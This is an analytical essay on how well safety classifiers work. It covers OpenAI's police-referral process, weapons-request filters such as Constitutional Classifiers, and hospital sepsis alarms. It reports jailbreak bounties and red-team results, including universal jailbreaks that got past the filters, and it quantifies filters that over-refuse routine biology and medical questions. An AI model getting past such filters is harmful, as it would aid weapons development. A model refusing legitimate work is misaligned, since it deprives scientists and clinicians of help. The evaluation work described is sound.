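O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible because a user who is about to attack may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects returning users and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems.

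Some of these changes probably came before the attack, since the letter was written only 16 days after the attack and O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have referred Van Rootselaar's account in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such re-check. Re-checking banned accounts would take much less work than screening everyone, and would be worth doing whenever the criteria change.

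OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation that rates the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

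### A million false flags

The people who do this reviewing face an extreme version of the base-rate problem. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, that 100 of them will commit serious violence in the next year, and that a detector flags all 100 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector will also flag about a million other people, so only one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous. (All these numbers are invented.)

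If a reviewer needs five minutes per user, reviewing a million users takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 46 people. A large company can afford that. Making the reviewers accurate enough is much harder. The table assumes that each round of review escalates 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly escalates 1% of the others.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Other users | Share who are dangerous |
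|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Left after the first review | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Left after the second review | 98 | 100 | 49% |

One round of excellent review would still send the police to about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. A second round would reduce this to about one harmless person for each dangerous one, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because both reviewers read the same chat. A novelist's convincing monologue for a school shooter could fool both, and so could a real attacker who claims to be writing a novel. A second review helps most if it adds information, such as the user's earlier conversations or an expert's judgement.

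OpenAI could raise the detector's threshold to reduce the number of flags, but the detector would then miss some of the 100, most likely those who reveal the least.

Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. A reviewer can see what a suspected abuse image shows, but reviewing a violent chat means predicting what the user will do months later, which the user may not have decided yet. If OpenAI bans a user and nothing happens, the reviewer can't tell whether the threat was empty or the ban helped. This also makes a realistic benchmark hard to build. Experts can label chats by how worrying they look, but a high score would then mean that the classifier agrees with the experts, who may be poor at predicting violence.

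Because so many flags are false, it makes sense to reserve police referrals for a few cases and use milder measures for the rest. OpenAI announced some of these measures on 30 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes them in detail. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. It will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and if that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks.

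Ending a chat by mistake does far less harm than an unwarranted police visit, so OpenAI can use a lower threshold for ending chats than for contacting the police. But a user who is cut off may switch to another chatbot, and OpenAI would then not see any clearer warning that followed.

### Two hundred referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. It said these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support.

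In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) followed up both links. One leads to a story about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over what the man typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

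If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But it probably isn't one of the 200, because he had been detained for 54 days by 13 August, which puts the start of his detention around 20 June, before the third quarter began. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Stalking can end in violence, but this case is weaker support for a claim about violent plots.

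Two cases could support the claim that referrals sometimes help, but they are weak evidence about the other referrals, on which OpenAI gave almost no detail. It published no figure for any earlier quarter, so it's unclear whether 200 is an increase. Even if it is, the looser criteria would have raised the number without any rise in threats. OpenAI also didn't say how many flags its reviewers read to select the 200, which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest, or how many involved people the police found harmless.

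Without the last two figures, the number is consistent with very different situations. If most of the 200 people were planning an attack, OpenAI has prevented a great deal of harm. If only five were, police may have visited the other 195 because of something they typed to ChatGPT.

### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish more, starting with a Community Safety Report that should appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026. Updates should follow every six months. According to Rijo, the report will explain how OpenAI detects and investigates threats, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data" on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular statistic.

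OpenAI already publishes regular counts in other areas. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child abuse reports to NCMEC and 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could easily add a count of referrals, but the following figures would be more informative.

| Figure | Use |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, and the share that reviewers dismissed | Estimating the detector's precision, at least by the reviewers' judgement |
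| Referrals under the old and the new criteria | Separating a rise in threats from a change in the rules |
| Police outcomes: no action, help offered, weapons removed, arrest | Estimating how many referrals were false alarms |
| Days from flag to referral | Checking whether warnings arrive in time |
| Banned users later found on a new account | Measuring part of the displacement |
| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and whether OpenAI had flagged them | Finding harm that the detector or the reviewers missed |

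Police outcomes would be the hardest to collect, because OpenAI depends on police forces in many countries to report back, and some will refuse while an investigation is open. Even a partial sample would help. An arrest rate alone could mislead, since the police sometimes arrest people who would never have acted, and sometimes prevent violence without an arrest, by talking to somebody or finding them treatment.

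### Pressure to report more, and less

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. In September, 30 people who were at the school during the attack also sued, followed later that month by British Columbia and the local school board. They argue that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that every claim is untested and that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. OpenAI disputes the allegations about its motives, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

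The case for a legal duty to report doesn't depend on who wins. Giansante notes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that Canadian banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat, while AI companies set their own threshold for reporting and face no penalty for getting it wrong. She thinks this arrangement will keep favouring inaction. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems are the ones making money from them.

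People who worry about privacy see the opposite danger, that reporting users to the police could cause harm. After OpenAI announced that it might refer imminent threats to the police, Futurism asked how the company would work out where users are and how it would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type threats into ChatGPT so that armed police raid that person's home. Even a perfect classifier would not prevent swatting, because it would correctly flag the threat without detecting that the name was false. Fear of a police visit may also stop angry or frightened people from confiding in a chatbot, including some it might have calmed down.

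A badly designed duty to report could make over-reporting worse. If a company can be sued for every attack it failed to report but faces no penalty for false alarms, its safest course is to report almost everything. Companies already send NCMEC millions of child abuse reports a year, but most of those concern a file that someone can check. Police who received thousands of ambiguous chats a day would have to repeat OpenAI's current review with less context, and could easily overlook a future attacker like Van Rootselaar.

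Canada's AI minister and Altman have reportedly discussed a compromise in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. A company with a reputation to protect would no longer make that decision, but more strangers would read private chats, nearly all of them from people who were never going to hurt anyone.

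## Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons

Filters against biological and chemical weapons act automatically, whereas people decide what to do when ChatGPT's monitoring flags a violent conversation. If a classifier scores a request or an answer as dangerous, the chatbot doesn't answer or stops halfway. Attacks with these weapons are so rare that a year without one is likely even without the filters, so counting attacks can't show whether the filters work. The case for them depends instead on tests and on an argument about what attackers would do.

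### How the filters work

AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a second layer of defence, built at Anthropic. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier scores the reply as the chatbot writes it. The system cuts the reply off as soon as the score passes a threshold.

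Anthropic trains both classifiers on artificial examples. It starts with a "constitution" that lists allowed kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and replies for each category, and Anthropic then has them translated, reworded and disguised using known jailbreak techniques. The allowed categories are essential because they teach the classifiers not to flag chemistry in general.

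Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which judges each reply together with the request that led to it. To save money, it works in two stages. The first is a probe, a tiny classifier that uses numbers the chatbot computes anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough on the probe to go to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

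final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm at that stage leads only to a second check.

### The bounty and the public test

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. This matters because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some got answers to several of the ten test questions, but nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the classifier had flagged the content correctly and an error in the surrounding software had let some of it through.

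The system they attacked was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The bounty result and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems.

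The 0.38-point increase wasn't statistically significant. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The success rate without filters depends heavily on the prompts. Only 14% of a sample of prompts that people wrote for the bounty succeeded against the ordinary chatbot, and adding the prototype's two classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. In both tests, the filters stopped about 95% of the prompts that would otherwise have worked.

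An attacker doesn't need most prompts to work, though. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes a week-long public test in February 2025 in which 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

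The public test favored the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. But a determined group outside the test could spend much longer than a week.

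### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four designs. They counted a breach as serious if one method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Refusals of real traffic | Serious breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
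| Replies judged together with requests | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| The same, in two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as 40 times cheaper, but they compare it with the most expensive design in the table. It is about 29 times cheaper than the older design. If the older filters added roughly 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1%.

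Refusals fell by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new design's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the same team measured it.

It is less clear that the final version is harder to break. At the older design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, but by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. The bounty programme for the two-stage design also produced none that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort. A bounty without a winner is therefore only moderate evidence that a filter would stop a skilled attacker.

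### What companies report from deployment

The final version's refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which Anthropic scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see which ones the filter would refuse. It would have refused about one request in 2,000. Very few users can be planning a chemical attack, so nearly all of those refusals would probably have been false alarms. The test couldn't measure field recall, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests the traffic contained.

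By late 2026, Anthropic was offering its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but this claim covers requests in general, so it is weak evidence about weapons filters. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) report in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that Google's models also sit behind a filter that can block a request before the model answers.

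Companies can also count blocked requests and banned accounts, or publish reports on people who tried to misuse their models. A well-documented case can prove that somebody tried, but nobody can tell from the totals how many attacks the filters prevented. This is because a student and a terrorist can ask the same question about anthrax, and many would-be attackers would have failed anyway.

### From a blocked answer to a prevented attack

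For a filter to prevent an attack, four things have to be true:

- The model would give the attacker real help.
- The attacker would try to use it.
- The filter would stop them.
- They couldn't get equally good help elsewhere.

Anthropic believes its recent models would give real help with such weapons. In September 2026, it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In June, it thought that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. But the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to make weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary.

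*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

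At least one team consisted of phage experts, so the exercise provides little evidence about beginners. The most direct test of how much a model helps beginners is a randomised trial in which some participants get a model without filters, others get only a search engine, and both groups attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. People's guesses about what they could have done alone are much weaker evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to run more evaluations with people, develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments.

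Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence agencies' latest threat assessment as evidence that attackers exist. In it, the agencies say that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. But states can employ their own experts and run their own models, so a filter on a public chatbot probably hinders them least. It would matter more to a small group without much expertise, and we can infer little from state programmes about whether such a group would use a chatbot.

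An attacker who did use an AI model would probably have to ask it many questions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Risky Business* reports OpenAI's view that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated requests, which gives a company time to notice. If a filter catches only half of all dangerous questions, and each question has an independent chance of being caught, someone who asks ten has a 99.9% chance of triggering the filter at least once. But the chances aren't independent, because a universal jailbreak that works for one question will probably work for the next. Triggering the filter also helps only if the company then investigates the account.

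Partial protection is also more valuable because an attacker needs many answers. The most successful tester in Anthropic's first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of a full answer at each step would get full answers for all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which they call illustrative, to suggest that filters could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because an attacker can try again or look up a missing step in a textbook.

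Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A beginner couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

The weakest assumption behind these filters may be that a refused attacker cannot get the answer elsewhere. *BioTIER* (2026) put dangerous biology questions to 52 leading models and found that the share answered varied by more than 90 percentage points between models. A handful refused nearly all the questions, but most answered some. So an attacker refused by one chatbot can often get an answer from another, although a weaker model's answer may be wrong or too vague to use.

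Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an even harder problem because the user controls the computer and can leave out any filter. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the free filters a responsible developer might add are also poor at this task. A filter on the best commercial model can therefore protect only against the help that model gives beyond what the best unfiltered model offers. Anthropic argued in its August post that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is true, the filter is valuable now, but its value will shrink as unfiltered models catch up. It could still delay attackers long enough for other defences to improve, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

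### Refused biologists

The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are most affected. If 1% of a chatbot's requests concern biology (an invented figure) and all false alarms occur on those requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic means that the chatbot refuses 5% of biology requests.

Wintermute and colleagues tested how filters treat professional work. Their benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In nearly every combination, the refusal rate was higher on the routine tasks than on the hazardous ones.

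Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could examine the task. GPT-5.5, for example, declined 4% of routine tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react more to alarming words than to the biology.

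The benchmark's design exaggerates the contrast. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning signs. The result doesn't mean that an open request for a weapon is more likely to get an answer than an ordinary biology question. A company might also reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks, which aren't perfectly safe. The tests ran on a platform from LatchBio, which employs several of the authors and has an interest in AI that biologists can use. Still, the benchmark shows that a filter can obstruct legitimate work while missing a well-hidden hazard.

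Medical questions can trigger refusals too. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran eight sets of questions through Fable 5 in the summer of 2026:

| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing rare diseases | 99.4% |
| Describing images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| Questions about biomedical papers | 20.0% |
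| US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text only | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images | 8.0% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. On the licensing exam, 92% of Fable's refusals were in the basic science part. Fable was right on 96.6% of the exam questions it answered, so the refusals kept users from a very capable model. For most of the licensing questions that Fable refused or got wrong, all three other models gave the right answer.

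Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't establish whether the weapons filter caused the refusals. It very probably caused many of them, since Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and it reports that this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. In Anthropic's products, blocked questions go to a less capable model, so users lose much less than if they got no answer. Okonkwo and colleagues' tests connected to the model directly, and no other model answered in its place.

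The update shows that many of the earlier refusals were avoidable. But Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development. Giving verified scientists a less restricted model would help more than adjusting the threshold, since a vaccine developer and an attacker may need the same information. However, scientists would have to apply for access, and an attacker with the right job might get it.

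### Acting on indirect evidence

Defenders of the filters can reply that engineers assess a nuclear plant's safety without waiting for a meltdown. They test the pumps and valves separately and estimate how likely these are to fail together. AI companies reason similarly. OpenAI switched on its biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help with a weapon. Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic.

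The reply is good if the risk is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and that filters would prevent a tenth of such attacks. The filters would save 100 lives a year on average, which would justify refusing a great many biology questions. If the yearly chance is one in a million, they would save one life every ten years, and delays to medical research could easily cause more deaths than that. People who disagree about the filters may have different estimates of this chance, and benchmark scores can't show which estimate is right.

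The comparison with nuclear plants is also limited because attackers look for new ways to get past a filter. Engineers have records of how often valves fail, but a filter that passed every test last year may not stop attackers now. The size of a possible catastrophe can't justify a particular filter by itself, since it would justify a useless one equally well. Companies still need evidence that their filter stops skilled people and that those people can't get better help elsewhere.

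## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It leads to about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Many hospitals therefore use alarms, safety classifiers that scan patients' records and warn staff when sepsis seems likely.

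Unlike attacks with biological weapons, deaths from sepsis are common, and hospitals record every death, so researchers can test whether an alarm saves lives, and some have. Together, studies of sepsis alarms have measured nearly every step from the alarm's score to the patient's outcome, although no single alarm has good evidence on all of these steps.

### The first Epic model

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

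In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, where its AUC was only 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its recall was 33% and its precision was 12%, less than twice what flagging patients at random would achieve. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so only about one flagged stay in 38 involved a septic patient whom staff were treating too late.

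Part of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor no new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy was 87% with no restriction on timing, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)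 compares the model's accuracy at that early stage to a coin toss.

Results varied widely between hospitals. Outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In two county emergency departments, the model had a recall of 14.7%, a precision of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Staff at one hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary.

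### Version 2

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

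| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision at 60% recall | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better everywhere, and Epic's own estimate of its AUC, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time. But the threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy the threshold another hospital uses.

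The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without having had a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model's scores aren't reliable that early without one. At the University of Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model warned of about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). This may matter less than it seems, because staff may notice someone who arrives that ill even without an alarm.

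A harder problem is that the researchers counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a doctor responds to an alarm by treating a patient who has no infection, the alarm may count as a correct prediction, and a septic patient whom nobody treats doesn't count as a miss. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to version 2, so the new alerts are less likely to have distorted the results much.

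Precision also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 at Tufts. The AUC was 0.86 for whole patients but 0.62 for individual predictions, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. Someone who stays three weeks gets about 2,000 scores, any of which might cross the threshold. The patient-level figure is useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside immediately needs the prediction-level figure. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

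Wong and colleagues didn't study whether version 2 reduces deaths.

### Prompt and late responders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked with nurses and intensive care doctors to develop another alarm, TREWS. In a study at several hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that patients were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjusting for differences between the patients.

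*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality, but nobody assigned patients to a prompt or late response. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, for example, when patients may do better regardless of response time.

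A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and that confirming an alert does nothing for the patient.

| Shift | Patients | Confirmed promptly | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 600 | 80% | 10% |
| Understaffed | 400 | 30% | 20% |

Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 72 die (12%), compared with 68 of the 400 others (17%). Prompt confirmation has no effect on deaths, but it seems to cut the death rate by 29% because 480 of the 600 prompt confirmations are on well-staffed shifts. Adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't correct for staffing, so the difference would remain.

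The bias could also hide some of the benefit, because clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look worst, and those patients are more likely to die. So the true effect could be larger or smaller than 18.7%. Even an unbiased comparison would show only the benefit of responding quickly, not the benefit of the alarm, because some clinicians would have treated the patient just as fast without it.

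Other studies use a different comparison. Researchers who introduced an alarm called COMPOSER in two American emergency departments found 17% fewer deaths afterwards than a statistical model predicted without it. This method is better in that it includes patients whose alerts nobody answered, but it also attributes the effect of any other improvements during that period to the alarm. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% reduction in deaths for an alarm in London hospitals.

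Averaging many such studies doesn't remove their biases. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis cited by Kshatri (2026) in *From AUC to Action*, found 19% fewer deaths with alarms, but only one of its 22 studies was a randomised trial.

### Switching wards on in random order

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for SCREEN, a much larger randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals. The trial's alarm used a simple rule called qSOFA and went off if a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

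SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alarm but chance decides when. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how it worked:

1. The hospitals installed the alarm on 45 wards in a masked form. The computer recorded which patients would have triggered an alert, but didn't show the alerts to staff.
2. The researchers randomly divided the wards into nine groups of five and put the groups in order.
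3. For the first two months, the alarm stayed masked on every ward.
4. At the start of each later two-month period, the next group's alarm became visible and stayed visible. Five wards had it in the second period, ten in the third and all 45 in the tenth.
5. The researchers then compared deaths with and without a visible alarm, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between wards and between periods.

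The random order means the keenest wards can't all go first. Randomising whole wards also makes sense because a nurse who has learned from the alerts may care for all her patients differently, including any in a control group.

In this design, most patients without the alarm come from early in the trial and most patients with it from late, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of the alarm. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers lengthened two of the periods, dropped two wards and left out data from wards that had become intensive care units.

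### What the trial found

JAMA published the results in 2025, and Critical Care Reviews describes them in detail. They cover 29,442 patients on wards with a visible alarm and 30,613 on wards with a masked one. An adjusted ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the visible alarm.

| Outcome | Visible alarm | Masked alarm | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
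| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

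In the first row, almost the same share of patients died in both groups, yet the alarm seems to have cut deaths by 15%. Both can be true if patients were more likely to die in the later periods. In this invented example, the alarm reduces deaths by 15% in both quiet and pandemic months.

| Period | Deaths without the alarm | Deaths with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet months | 240 of 8,000 (3.0%) | 51 of 2,000 (2.55%) |
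| Pandemic months | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 272 of 8,000 (3.4%) |
| Total | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) | 323 of 10,000 (3.2%) |

The totals are almost equal because most of the patients with the alarm came in the deadlier months.

Something like this probably happened in SCREEN. On wards with the visible alarm, more patients had weakened immune systems, and 11.8% had a Covid-19 diagnosis on admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with the masked alarm. However, 14.6% of patients on wards with the visible alarm met the rule for an alert, compared with 17.6% on the other wards, which suggests that they were, if anything, less ill. Staff who could see the alerts may also have recorded vital signs differently.

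Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that this trial shouldn't lead hospitals to change anything. It calls the benefit minuscule and uses the unadjusted rates to put it at one death prevented per 1,000 patients. This is a mistake, because the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with the alarm. On the adjusted estimate, the alarm prevented one death for every 206 patients, which would be a very good result for an on-screen message. The disagreement is therefore about whether to trust the adjustment.

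The changes in treatment offer a rough check on the estimate of one death prevented per 206 patients, which would mean about 143 lives saved in the trial. Among the 4,299 patients with a visible alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2% of those with a masked alert. That is about 370 more people on antibiotics, and it is hard to believe that treatment saved more than a third of them. Other patients may have received their antibiotics sooner, and the training may have improved care for patients who never triggered an alert. Still, the lower end of the trial's estimate, about 70 lives, seems more plausible than 143.

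The count also leaves out anyone who died after going home. Sensible Medicine reasonably objects to this because a treatment that only changes where people die is not a success. Stays were slightly shorter with the alarm (a median of 3.7 days against 3.9), so a few patients could have died after leaving the hospital instead of in it.

### Side effects

*C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotic use, so the increase is consistent with more patients with alerts receiving antibiotics. But the average number of days without antibiotics hardly differed between the groups, and multidrug-resistant bacteria became less common, so the evidence that the alarm led to overuse of antibiotics is mixed.

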